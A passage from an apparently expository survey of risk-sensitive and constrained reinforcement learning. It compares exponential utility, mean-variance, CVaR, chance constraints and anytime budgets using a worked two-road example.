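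In reinforcement learning, this view is close to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of one scalar signal. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives it two readings. The modest one is advice to concentrate research on single-objective problems because the field will advance fastest that way. The ambitious one is that a single reward function suffices for any problem, and CMDPs go directly against this. The case for a risk-sensitive objective needs only one objective, which may depend on the whole distribution of the total, not just its mean. A later section discusses whether a scalar reward can always express such an objective.

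### What a limit implies about preferences

A limit is odd if it is read as a preference. The road agent gains nothing by reducing its mean damage below the limit of 2, yet no amount of extra reward can make up for exceeding the limit, even slightly. For example, a policy with p = 0.401 has a mean damage of 2.005 and ranks below every permitted policy, including p = 0, which earns 1.6 less.

A limit on a mean also violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. Under this axiom, someone who prefers lottery A to lottery B must not reverse that preference when both are mixed with a third lottery C in the same proportion. With a limit of 2, the long road ranks above the short one because the short one is forbidden. If each road is then mixed with the long road, which is taken with probability 0.6, the long road is unchanged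 and still has a reward of 6. The other mixture takes the short road with probability 0.4, meets the limit and earns 7.6, so it ranks above the long road.

In *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, Marthe, Garivier and Vernade (2023) recall the theorem that any continuous ranking satisfying the independence axiom is equivalent to ranking by an expected utility E[f(Z)], where Z is the outcome and f is some function of it. An expected utility is linear in the probabilities of a mixture, so an agent that maximises one never gains by tossing a coin. From this point of view, the coin toss in the optimal CMDP policy indicates an incoherent preference.

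The strength of this argument depends on where the limit came from. The axioms apply to one person's preferences, and a power limit in a transmitter's licence is not a preference of the engineer who complies with it. The argument is stronger against a designer who set the limit to express their own caution, and who would probably accept a mean damage of 2.005 for a large enough reward.

### Exponential utility

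The classic risk-sensitive objective for MDPs is the exponential utility that Howard and Matheson studied in 1972. For a total cost D and a risk parameter b > 0, the agent minimises

U_b(D) = (1/b) log E[exp(bD)].

The exponential gives large costs disproportionate weight. The logarithm and the factor 1/b convert the result back into units of cost, so U_b(D) is the guaranteed cost the agent considers as bad as the gamble D.

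For small b, one can expand the exponential as 1 + bD + b²D²/2 and the logarithm of 1 + x as x − x²/2. Collecting terms gives

U_b(D) = E[D] + (b/2) Var(D) + terms of order b² and higher.

As b approaches zero, only the mean remains. If D has a normal distribution, the first two terms give the exact value. Marthe and colleagues omit the factor 1/2 in their formula for the normal case.

To apply this to the road, the designer must first combine reward and damage into a single cost. Suppose half a unit of reward offsets one unit of damage. The long road then has a cost of −6, and the short road has a cost of −10, or 15 if there is an accident. The short road's mean cost is −7.5, so a risk-neutral agent takes it.

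| Risk parameter, b | Short road, exact U_b | Short road, mean + (b/2) variance | Long road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.5 | −7.5 | −6 |
| 0.01 | −7.20 | −7.22 | −6 |
| 0.04 | −6.04 | −6.38 | −6 |
| 0.05 | −5.55 | −6.09 | −6 |
| 0.1 | −2.49 | −4.69 | −6 |

The agent switches to the long road when b exceeds about 0.041. At b = 0.05 the two-term approximation still favours the short road, because it leaves out the skew of a rare, large loss.

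Exponential utility has a recursion of the same kind as the mean, which makes it attractive for sequential problems. If the agent pays c now and D′ later, then exp(b(c + D′)) = exp(bc) exp(bD′), so the cost already paid is a constant factor that cannot change which action is best. For a run of H steps without discounting, the best value from state s at step h is

V_h(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + (1/b) log Σ P(s′ | s, a) exp(b V_{h+1}(s′)) },

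where the sum runs over next states s′ and V is zero after the last step. An algorithm can work backwards from the end exactly as in an ordinary MDP, and it finds a deterministic policy that depends only on the state and the step. Marthe and colleagues also describe a version of Q-learning, a standard method for learning action values from samples, that optimises exponential utility when the transition probabilities are unknown.

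Discounting complicates this because costs from step h onwards are multiplied by γʰ in the total, which shrinks the effective risk parameter from b to γʰb. With γ = 0.9, an agent is about a third as risk-averse after ten steps as it was at the start. Dynamic programming still works if the utility changes from step to step, but Marthe and colleagues point out that the optimal policy is then no longer stationary.

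### Mean and variance

The expansion suggests a simpler objective, E[D] + β Var(D). Matthew Sobel showed in 1982 how to compute the variance of a discounted total for a fixed policy. The version that Prashanth and Fu give uses the second moment M(s) = E[D²] from state s together with the mean J(s). For a policy that takes action a in state s, squaring D = c + γD′ gives

M(s) = c² + 2γc E[J(s′)] + γ² E[M(s′)],

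and the variance is M(s) − J(s)². This pair of equations has a unique solution, which an agent can also estimate from samples.

Optimising the variance is harder because the recursion for the variance itself is not monotone, so a lower variance in every later state can mean a higher variance overall. Suppose a fair coin sends the agent either to state A, where it incurs a cost of 10, or to state B, where it can choose between no cost and a gamble that costs 8 or 12 with equal probability. In B, choosing no cost has zero variance, and the gamble has a variance of 4. But from the start, choosing no cost in B gives a total of 10 or 0, with a variance of 25, while the gamble gives a total of 10, 8 or 12, with a variance of 2.

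With β = 0.25, the agent scores the free option at 5 + 6.25 = 11.25 and the gamble at 10 + 0.5 = 10.5. Lower scores are better, so it plans to take the gamble, incurring a cost of about 10 in B when it could incur none. The gamble's cost is never lower than the free option's and is sometimes 12 higher, so no one could sensibly prefer it. Once the agent is in B, the free option scores better under the same objective, so the agent abandons its plan.

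Prashanth and Fu note that mean-variance's lack of monotonicity rules out policy iteration, the standard method that improves a policy state by state. Exponential utility is monotonic, since a lower cost in any outcome always improves it. It approximates mean-variance only when b is small given the size of the costs, so the two are different objectives.

### CVaR of the whole run

An agent may instead minimise the CVaR of the total cost, which researchers call static CVaR because the measure applies once, to the whole run. An agent can never lower its CVaR by turning down a guaranteed reduction in cost, but the best policy generally has to depend on past costs.

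Suppose the road trip is on the second day of a journey. On the first day, a storm causes a loss of 100 with probability 2%, whatever the agent does. The road costs are the ones in the table, and the agent minimizes CVaR over the worst 5% of cases. Storms make up two fifths of those cases.

- If the agent always takes the long road, the other three fifths have a total cost of −6, and the CVaR is 0.4 × 94 + 0.6 × (−6) = 34.
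- If it always takes the short road, accidents on journeys without a storm fill the other three fifths, and the CVaR is 0.4 × 92.5 + 0.6 × 15 = 46.
- If it takes the short road only after a storm, the CVaR is 0.4 × 92.5 + 0.6 × (−6) = 33.4.

The last policy is the best, and no policy that ignores the first day can match it. After a storm, the journey is among the worst 5% on either road, so only the mean cost matters, and it is lower on the short road. Without a storm, an accident would put the journey in the worst 5%, so the agent takes the safer road.

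A method from Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott (2011) makes this memory explicit. It uses Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which expresses CVaR as a minimum over a reserve c. For a fixed c, the agent minimises the mean excess of D over c. This is an ordinary MDP if the state includes the cost so far and the excess is counted once, at the end of the run. The algorithm then searches for the best c, which is −6 in the storm example. After a storm, every possible total exceeds −6, so the excess rises one for one with the cost and the agent is risk-neutral. Without a storm, the mean excess is 0 on the long road and 2.1 on the short road.

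The drawback is that the state must also include the cost so far, which is continuous even if the original MDP is finite. An agent that learns from samples also gets no feedback until the run ends. Luo and Delage (2026) report in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that practitioners often settle for policies that depend only on the current state, which are simpler and have performed well in tests. In the storm example, this choice would worsen the result by 0.6.

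The example also shows that static CVaR is not time-consistent. An objective is time-consistent if a plan that is optimal at the start stays optimal when the agent later re-evaluates its remaining options by the same criterion. On the second day, the remaining CVaR is −6 on the long road and 15 on the short one, with or without a storm. An agent that re-evaluates therefore always takes the long road, contrary to its original plan. To follow the plan, it must act less cautiously after a disaster, which few people would want from a vehicle.

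### A decomposition that overstates safety

Many researchers have preferred to use the current risk level, a number between 0 and 1, as the extra variable instead of the cost so far. A 2015 paper by Yinlam Chow and colleagues popularized this approach. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this approach can give the wrong answer however finely one divides the risk levels.

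The approach rests on an identity that, applied step by step, correctly evaluates the CVaR of a fixed policy. For rewards, CVaR is the average over the worst share τ of cases. An imagined adversary chooses the fraction ζ(s) of these cases that comes from each next state s, but no state can supply more than its own probability p(s). The cases from state s are then the worst τζ(s)/p(s) of the cases in that state. The policy's CVaR is the lowest value the adversary can achieve for the average of the next states' CVaRs at these new risk levels, weighted by ζ(s).

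The error arises in optimisation. The agent commits to a policy and the adversary responds by choosing ζ, so the correct value is a maximum over policies of a minimum over ζ. The dynamic programme lets the agent choose the best action separately for each risk level, as if it chose after the adversary. This reverses the order of the maximum and the minimum, which can raise the result but never lower it.

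In Hau and colleagues' counterexample, τ is 0.5 and a run starts in one of two states with equal probability. The second state always gives a reward of 10. In the first, a safe action gives 0 and a risky one gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. With the safe action, the worst half of outcomes are 0, so the CVaR is 0. With the risky action, the worst half contains −50 with probability 0.2 and 10 with probability 0.3, so the CVaR is (−10 + 3)/0.5 = −14. The optimal CVaR is therefore 0.

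In the dynamic programme, the adversary chooses ζ, the fraction of bad cases that come from the first state. The safe action is worth 10 − 10ζ, and the risky action the larger of 10 − 60ζ and 90ζ − 50. If the agent can respond to ζ, the adversary's best choice is ζ = 0.6, where both actions are worth 4. The programme therefore returns a CVaR of 4, which is higher than any policy attains. Overestimating is worse than underestimating for a safety measure, and Hau and colleagues list several later methods that relied on the result, including an application to motion planning for automated vehicles.

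The method that uses the cost so far is unaffected. A risk-level decomposition also works for VaR, because its extra variable enters through a maximum, and swapping the order of two maximisations doesn't change the value. Luo and Delage use this fact in training by adding a VaR term to the CVaR objective so that the agent can learn from all of its sampled runs.

### Which objectives allow exact dynamic programming

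Marthe and colleagues determine which objectives an agent can optimise exactly without enlarging the state, for undiscounted runs of fixed length. They consider a procedure that stores the entire distribution of future returns at each state and works backwards, choosing the action whose distribution scores best. This is the most general procedure of its kind, so if it fails for some objective, no recursion on the original states can succeed.

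They show that the procedure works in every MDP only if the objective has two properties. The first is independence, which is needed because the agent chooses its action in one state without regard to what might happen in others. The second is that adding the same amount to every outcome never reverses a preference, which is needed because the agent chooses without regard to what it has already earned. Among continuous objectives, only expected utilities satisfy independence, and the second property leaves only the mean and the exponential utilities. CVaR therefore fails. VaR is not continuous, so this classification does not cover it, but it also fails because it violates independence.

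The theorem doesn't contradict the methods for CVaR and VaR above, since both enlarge the state, and it doesn't rule out evaluating a fixed policy. Marthe and colleagues prove that if an algorithm stores N quantiles of the return at each state, its error for CVaR is at most proportional to H²/N, where H is the number of steps. In a test with 70 steps and 1,000 quantiles, the error grew with H², as in the bound.

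The theorem shows that exponential utility is convenient for the algorithm, which is a weak reason to adopt it as a preference. Exponential utility implies that past losses never affect the choice between future gambles. That may suit a large company, but a trader one bad day from bankruptcy has good reason to take past losses into account. A designer can still use any other expected utility of the total if they are willing to include the running total in the state.

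### Nested risk measures

Another way to guarantee time consistency is to apply the risk measure at every step. In a nested objective, the value of a state is the immediate cost plus the risk of the next state's value:

V(s) = min over a of { c(s, a) + ρ(V(s′)) },

where ρ might be CVaR. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) develops the theory for unbounded costs and cites a result that the only time-consistent risk measures are those that iterate static ones. Past costs drop out, and in the storm example the agent always takes the long road.

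The nested value is hard to interpret. On a single trip by the short road, the CVaR of damage is 50. For two independent trips, the nested value is 50 + 50 = 100, the damage when both trips end in accidents, which happens in only 1% of cases. The static CVaR of the total is 60. For ten trips, the nested value is 500, the damage from ten accidents in a row, while the static value is about 165. A designer who asks for protection against the worst 5% of outcomes at each step therefore gets protection against far rarer outcomes over the whole run, and the discrepancy grows with the number of steps.

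With exponential utility, the nested and static values are equal because the logarithm at each step cancels the exponential at the previous one. This risk measure is therefore time-consistent and still describes the distribution of the total.

### Haviv's objection to expected limits

Constrained problems also have a consistency problem. Haviv found in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle. Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011) reproduce his example in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*.

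From the start state, the system moves with probability one half into region 1, where it stays forever, receives no reward and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches state y, the only state where the agent has a choice. Action a leads to region 2, where the reward is 10 per step. Action b leads to region 3, where the reward is 20 per step and the system spends 10% of its time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5%.

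Calculated from the start state, the risk of planning to take action b in y is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 10% = 15%. This exceeds the limit, so the agent must plan to take a. For an agent that starts in y, the risk of b is only 10%, which is within the limit, and b gives twice the reward of a. An agent that reaches y from the start state therefore gives up half the reward it could get there because of a region it can no longer enter.

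Chong and colleagues reply that the policy is still optimal in y, but for a problem with a different limit. Region 1 uses up 0.5 × 20% = 10 percentage points of the allowance, leaving 2.5. Only half of cases reach y, so the limit there is 2.5%/0.5 = 5%, which action b exceeds. Adjusting the limit in this way restores a form of Bellman's principle without changing the original problem.

They suspect that Haviv would not be satisfied, since the limit in y still depends on events that did not happen. The limit can also become too loose. Suppose the agent reached y in only 10% of cases and never entered a bad state in the others. The limit in y would be 12.5%/0.1 = 125%, so the agent could spend all its time there in bad states. This may be reasonable for the operator of a large fleet, because the limit applies to the fleet's average, but it offers little to a passenger whose vehicle reaches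 y.

The other reply is to impose the limit on every run. *Multichain Markov decision processes with a sample path constraint* (1991) requires the long-run average cost to stay within the limit with probability one, and according to Haviv this kind of constraint does not have the defect. For discounted costs, *Dynamic programming in constrained Markov decision processes* (Piunovskiy, 2006) shows that limiting the total cost of every run turns the problem into a standard MDP. The state can include the remaining budget B, which becomes (B − c)/γ after a cost c. Only costs the agent has incurred reduce the budget, so costs it might have incurred on other paths are irrelevant.

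Suppose the road agent makes two trips, without discounting, and total damage must never exceed 50. It takes the short road on the first day. If it has an accident, the damage budget is used up, so it takes the long road on the second day; otherwise it takes the short road again. Its mean reward is 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6 = 19.6. Unlike the CVaR agent after the storm, this agent becomes more careful after a loss.

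But limiting the cost of every run is a different problem from limiting the mean. On a single trip with a limit of 2, the mean version allows p = 0.4 and a reward of 7.6. The every-run version forbids the short road completely, and would do so even if accidents happened once in a million trips. In Haviv's example, the every-run limit is impossible to meet from the start, because half of all runs end in region 1 whatever the agent does. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the agent can control.

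### Choosing the risk parameter

The complaint that few people have an intuition for β also applies to b, because a value such as 0.041 means little to an engineer or a regulator. The value of b also depends on the units of cost. A designer who counts costs in dimes instead of dollars must divide b by ten to keep the same preferences.

A designer can choose b by answering questions about simple gambles. If the designer would accept a certain loss of at most 4 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 25, then b ≈ 0.041, the value at which the two roads tie. The designer can then check this value against other gambles. With the same b, the designer would accept a certain loss of about 2.1 to avoid a 5% chance of losing 25, which seems reasonable, but also a certain loss of about 944 to avoid a 10% chance of losing 1,000, which most people would refuse. A single answer can therefore fix b only for losses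 of similar size. CVaR is easier to specify because its parameter is the share of cases that count as bad.

Prashanth and Fu, who favour limits, point out that one can also calculate the risk parameter b that a limit implies. A designer could therefore state a tolerable variance and derive b from it. But the derived value depends on the transition probabilities, so the same limit implies a different b in each environment. If b is fixed instead, the amount of risk differs between environments, because the agent takes more risk where the reward for it is higher. A designer whose attitude to risk is the same in every environment should fix b and let the amount of risk vary. If there is a legal or physical ceiling, the designer should fix the limit.

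## Limiting probabilities and tails instead of averages

The designer of a constraint must choose which feature of the cost to limit. A standard CMDP limits the mean, so its constraint doesn't account for the spread of the cost, just as an ordinary RL objective doesn't account for the spread of the reward. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this formulation risk-neutral for that reason. According to *SteinGate* (2026), limiting the mean lets a policy offset rare catastrophic failures with a large number of safe runs.

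For example, under a mean-damage limit of 2, the agent in the road problem takes the short road with probability 0.4. It does no damage on 96% of trips, but its average damage over the worst 5% is 40. The table compares this policy with the best policies under three other limits.

| Limit | Best p | Mean reward | Mean damage | Accident probability | CVaR of damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean damage at most 2 | 0.4 | 7.6 | 2 | 4% | 40 |
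| Accident probability at most 5% | 0.5 | 8 | 2.5 | 5% | 50 |
| CVaR of damage at most 20 | 0.2 | 6.8 | 1 | 2% | 20 |
| No damage on any trip | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The order of the rows depends on the numbers chosen for the limits. A mean-damage limit of 1 would also lead to p = 0.2, because all accidents are the same size and so every limit amounts to a ceiling on p. The type of limit matters once accidents vary in size and frequency. In the next table, a trip on the short road always has a mean damage of 5, but the accidents range from frequent and small to rare and enormous.

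| Accidents on the short road | Highest p, mean damage ≤ 2 | Highest p, accident probability ≤ 5% | Highest p, CVaR ≤ 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of 10 damage | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10% chance of 50 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 1% chance of 500 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1% chance of 5,000 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.2 |

The mean limit allows the same p in every row. The limit on accident probability restricts small, frequent accidents most and rare, enormous ones not at all. The CVaR limit is stricter about rare, enormous accidents than about small, frequent ones, but it treats the last two rows alike because CVaR is risk-neutral inside the tail. When accidents happen on fewer than 5% of trips, they all fall within the worst 5%, so CVaR is 20 times the mean.

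Most standard algorithms limit the mean cost. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) lists five well-known examples, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, and points out that a limit on the mean does not determine how cost is distributed across episodes. It also mentions a 2026 method that trains with a CVaR limit but reports only mean costs in its main benchmark tables, so it is hard to tell whether the limit worked.

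### The probability of reaching an error state

The simplest alternative is to name the states that the agent should stay out of and limit the probability of reaching them. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, a paper that first came out in 2005, have in mind a chemical plant that may explode if the pressure gets too high. The return is the plant's yield, and they think it inappropriate to subtract the cost of an explosion from it when lives are at stake. For a set Φ of error states, they define the risk of a policy π from a starting state x as

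ρ(x) = P(the run reaches a state in Φ | s₀ = x),

and require ρ(x) ≤ ω for every starting state of interest. Since the limit applies to each starting state separately, safe starts cannot offset dangerous ones, as they can in a standard CMDP.

This probability is also an expected cost. When a run reaches an error state, Geibel and Wysotzki end it by moving the agent to a single extra state, where nothing further happens. That move costs 1, and every other step costs 0. A run's total cost is therefore 1 if it reaches an error state and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected total cost equals the probability of reaching an error state. The problem becomes a CMDP with a limit of ω on the expected total cost.

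The cost must not be discounted, however, or the total is no longer a probability. If the agent takes the short road every day until its first accident, an accident is certain to happen eventually, so the risk is 1. If an accident on day t counts only 0.9ᵗ, starting from day 0, the discounted risk is 0.1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 0.53. Geibel and Wysotzki consider this version because it makes their algorithm more stable, and they interpret it as the risk in a process that ends after each step with probability 1 − γ, here 10%. For a process that continues indefinitely, it understates the risk.

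If the reward is discounted and the risk is not, the theorem that a stationary policy is enough no longer applies. Suppose the agent makes daily trips indefinitely, continues after accidents, and must keep the probability of ever having one at or below 5%. A stationary policy that takes the short road with any probability p above 0 will eventually have an accident, so the agent must always take the long road. An agent that knows the date can take the short road with probability 0.5 on the first day and the long road from then on. This adds 2 to its mean reward and stays within the limit.

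Geibel and Wysotzki tested their approach on a tank that feeds a distillation column. The outflow should stay near 0.8 over 16 steps, and the tank level must stay within a permitted range despite random inflows. A risk measure on the reward can miss the danger in this task, because an agent that always sets the outflow to 0.8 gets the best possible return in every run, with no variance, even when the tank overflows. In their experiments, a learner sensitive to the variability of the return found this policy whatever its risk setting.

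With a permitted violation probability of 10%, the paper's controller had a total squared deviation from the target outflow of 0.020, compared with 0.048 for an earlier method based on mathematical programming. But the paper's controller could observe the tank level during the run, while the earlier method fixed all its outflows in advance. A version of the controller that could not observe the level did worse than the earlier method at 10%, with a deviation of 0.062, and slightly better at 20%, with 0.010 against 0.012. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from observing the tank level.

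This kind of limit covers any entry into Φ, but it treats all error states as equally bad. A designer who wants to distinguish a scratched bumper from a pedestrian's death needs separate limits for them, or a measure that depends on the size of the loss.

### Joint chance constraints

Some systems carry on after a violation. A drone may leave its permitted corridor and come back. A joint chance constraint requires the whole run to be safe with high probability:

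P(sₕ is unsafe for at least one step h ≤ H) ≤ δ.

A separate limit on each step is much weaker. An agent that makes 100 independent trips at p = 0.5 has only a 5% chance of an accident on each trip, but a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰) of having at least one.

Ono, Pavone and colleagues, in *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration*, note that earlier methods for constrained dynamic programming cannot handle joint constraints because they need a constraint that is a sum of one-step costs. One way around this is to enlarge the state. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) gives an exact method whose state includes an entire function, and acknowledges that such a state space is very complex. Much less is necessary. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (2023) adds a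 single binary variable that records whether the run has been safe so far. In the notation of *Joint Chance Constrained Optimal Control via Linear Programming* (2024), it changes according to

bₖ₊₁ = bₖ × 1{sₖ₊₁ is safe},

where 1{…} equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The variable starts at 1 in a safe state and stays at 0 after the first violation. The agent can then incur a cost of 1 when b drops to 0, which makes the constraint a sum of one-step costs again. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) extends this approach to runs without a fixed end.

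The binary variable also changes the agent's behaviour in a way few designers would want. Suppose the agent makes two trips, and the probability of at least one accident must not exceed 5%. The best policy is as follows.

- On the first day, take the short road with probability 0.5.
- If there was an accident on the first day, take the short road on the second.
- Otherwise, take the long road on the second day.

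The agent uses up the whole risk allowance on the first day, and after an accident it has no reason to be careful. Its mean reward is 8 + 0.05 × 10 + 0.95 × 6 = 14.2, while a policy that ignores the first day's outcome can earn at most 14.03. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* warns that such policies can be "controversial" in many applications. Geibel and Wysotzki accept the logic for their tank because violations after the first do not make things worse as far as the constraint is concerned, but this would be hard to defend for a vehicle that has just hit someone.

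The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, avoids the extra variable. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so

P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ Σₕ P(sₕ is unsafe) = E[number of unsafe steps].

Keeping the expected number of unsafe steps at or below δ guarantees that the joint constraint holds, and this limit is an ordinary CMDP constraint on the original states. Ono and colleagues use this substitution. The trade magazine Tech Briefs calls the idea behind it risk allocation, in which the designer's total risk allowance is divided among the steps, with more going where risk brings a larger gain. It adds that an arbitrary penalty on failure states cannot explicitly bound the probability of failure.

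In the example with two trips, limiting the expected number of accidents to 0.05 gives a mean reward of 14, only 0.2 below the exact optimum. This limit rules out the policy that is reckless after an accident, because its expected number of accidents is 0.055. Counting every violation therefore approximates the stated constraint, but it may better describe what the designer wanted.

The union bound is much looser when violations last for many steps. If a robot has a 1% chance per run of entering an unsafe area and stays there for 20 steps when it does, its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.2. Under a 5% limit, the union bound would rule out this robot's policy, although the robot enters the unsafe area in only 1% of runs.

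### Chance constraints on a total cost

Damage, energy and money add up over a run, and often no single state is unsafe. A chance constraint on the total cost D has the form

P(D > d) ≤ δ.

A chance constraint limits the probability of overrunning a budget d but ignores the size of the overrun. Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria*, consider it particularly useful when there is a well-defined failure, such as a collision between a robot and an obstacle. Their version is P(D ≥ α) ≤ β, where α is the cost threshold and β the probability. In their CVaR constraint, α is instead the confidence level and β the threshold. The choice between > and ≥ also matters when costs are discrete. On a single trip with a threshold of 50, an accident costing exactly 50 counts as a violation under their version but not under the one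 above.

The agent generally needs to know how much cost it has already incurred. Suppose it makes two trips, one per day, and the probability that total damage exceeds 50 may be at most 0.4%. Damage exceeds 50 only if there are two accidents. The best policy takes the short road on the first day. On the second day, it takes the short road again if there was no accident, and with probability 0.4 if there was one. Two accidents then happen with probability 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.4%, and the mean reward is 10 + 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 7.6 = 19.76. An agent that cannot remember the damage has to choose a probability of taking the short road for each day such that the product of the two is at most 0.4, so its mean reward is at most 17.6.

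Adding the running total to the state solves this in principle. The final step of a run can then have a cost of 1 if the total exceeds d and 0 otherwise, which turns the chance constraint into a limit on an expected cost. *SteinGate* uses a more general constraint, E[h(D)] ≤ limit, where D is the total and the designer chooses h. Setting h(D) = D gives the ordinary mean limit, and setting h to 1 above d and 0 elsewhere gives the chance constraint. Every problem of this form is a CMDP on the enlarged state space.

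Adding the running total to the state can greatly increase the number of states. In *Reinforcement Learning for MDPs with Constraints*, Geibel divides the possible totals into N intervals, which multiplies the number of states by N. If costs are discounted, his method also records the step number, because a cost at step t is multiplied by γᵗ. With runs of up to T steps, the number of states then grows by a factor of N × T. In his experiments on randomly generated problems with at most 50 states, this method performed worst of four. The best method used a linear programme with a limit on the mean cost, and Geibel varied that limit until the probability of violation was acceptable.

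Geibel attributes the worse result of the method with more information to its larger state space and to errors from sorting the totals into intervals. He also found that the linear programme's policies rarely randomised, so allowing randomisation helped little. These were small experiments from 2006 that used tables of action values, so they are weak evidence about neural networks, which can take the running total as one more input. They do show that a policy class can contain a better policy that the learning algorithm fails to find.

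### CVaR constraints

A limit on CVaR takes account of how bad the worst cases are. Chow and colleagues minimise an expected cost, but in terms of reward their problem is

maximise J(π) subject to CVaR_α(D) ≤ β.

CVaR is awkward to enforce directly because the boundary of the worst 5% moves whenever the policy changes. Chow and colleagues therefore use Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, which writes CVaR as a minimum over a reserve, and let the agent choose the reserve ν together with the policy:

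maximise J(π) over π and ν, subject to ν + E[max(D − ν, 0)] / (1 − α) ≤ β.

The two problems are equivalent. If a policy satisfies the CVaR limit, it also satisfies the new constraint when ν is the value at risk, because the left side then equals the CVaR. Conversely, the left side is never below the CVaR, so a policy that satisfies the new constraint for some ν also satisfies the original. For the road policy p = 0.2, the reserve ν = 0 gives the true CVaR, 20. With ν = 10, the left side is 10 + 20 × 0.02 × 40 = 26, so the constraint would wrongly reject the policy under a limit of 20.

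As in Bäuerle and Ott's method, the agent must track the cost so far. Chow and colleagues add a variable z that starts at ν and becomes

z′ = (z − c)/γ

after a step with cost c. This is the remaining reserve, measured in the units of the current step, so the agent doesn't need the step number to interpret it. At the end of the run there is a penalty of λ × max(−z, 0)/(1 − α), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier. After discounting, this equals λ/(1 − α) times the excess of D over ν. For fixed ν and λ, the problem is then an ordinary MDP on the enlarged states. Their algorithms adjust the policy, ν and λ together, and a later section covers how.

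Chow and colleagues state that some deterministic policy is optimal for CVaR-constrained problems, provided it can depend on the step number, the current state and the accumulated cost. They cite Bäuerle and Ott, whose method for minimising CVaR does produce such a policy. But the road example shows that such a policy isn't always optimal when CVaR is a constraint. A single trip has no earlier history for the policy to depend on, so the only deterministic policies are p = 0 and p = 1. A CVaR limit of 20 rules out p = 1, and p = 0 earns 6, while the random policy p = 0.2 meets the limit and earns 6.8.

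Because a CVaR limit depends on rare cases, an agent may see few examples of what it has to avoid. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) places a CVaR limit on a robot's total cost per episode and adds to that cost when the robot gets too close to obstacles, so the agent receives a signal before it collides with anything. This should help the agent learn, but the limit then applies partly to near misses, which makes its numerical value less informative about collisions.

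Readers also need to check which share of cases a paper averages. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* first defines CVaR as the average over the worst share α, then gives a formula in which the worst share is 1 − α. With α = 0.05, the definition averages the worst 5% of cases, while the formula averages the worst 95%.

### Limits that hold with certainty at every moment

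McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that someone who is being harmed will take no comfort from a policy's expected or probable safety. They require

P(c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every k ≤ H) = 1,

so the accumulated cost may never exceed the budget B at any time in any run. If costs cannot be negative, it is enough to check the total at the end, as in the every-run limit that Piunovskiy studies. The difference matters when costs can be negative. In McMahan and Zhu's example, a vehicle's cost is the fuel it burns, its budget is the capacity of the tank, and refuelling is a negative cost. With a tank of 50 litres, a plan to burn 60 and then take on 20 has a total of only 40, but the vehicle stops before it reaches the pump.

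Here too the agent must keep track of its accumulated cost. In the earlier example of two road trips with a damage budget of 50, the best policy earns 19.6 on average. A policy that does not depend on whether there was an accident on the first day must take the long road on at least one day, and earns at most 16. McMahan and Zhu prove that the loss from ignoring past costs can be arbitrarily large, even with one state, two actions and two steps.

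The method builds the enlarged state space forwards from the start, where the accumulated cost is 0. For each reachable combination of state and accumulated cost, it allows only actions that cannot push the total over the budget, then adds the combinations those actions can lead to. In the road example, the second day has two combinations, with accumulated damage of 0 or 50. The short road is allowed at 0 but forbidden at 50, because another accident would bring the total to 100, which is over the budget. The result is an MDP without constraints, which any standard algorithm can solve.

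An action that is safe now can still lead to a dead end. A driver with a nearly empty tank may turn onto a motorway without exceeding the fuel budget, but then be unable to avoid running out. The forward construction can include these dead ends, so the planner has to look ahead to avoid them. McMahan and Zhu show that dead ends can't occur if an action with no cost is always available, like the long road.

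Unlike the other limits, a constraint that must hold with certainty never requires randomisation. If a random policy satisfies it, every action the policy might choose must be safe, so the agent can always choose the one with the highest value. Szepesvári's concerns about explaining a coin toss to the public therefore don't apply.

Like Piunovskiy's every-run limit, this one forbids violations no matter how unlikely they are. Even a small cut in the budget can greatly reduce the best mean reward. If the budget for the two road trips falls from 50 to 49.9, that reward drops from 19.6 to 12, because a single accident would then exceed the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove that the optimal value can jump like this when costs or budgets change, which rules out linear programming and other standard methods for CMDPs. Finding the best policy is also NP-hard in general, and a later section covers when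 approximation is possible.

Learning algorithms often target these limits by putting the remaining budget in the state. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) describes one such algorithm from 2022, Sauté RL, which also reshapes the objective to discourage overruns. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) find in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that ready-made software mostly covers limits on the expected total and limits that the total must meet with certainty. They expect the second kind to bring more safety and less reward.

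### What one limit guarantees about another

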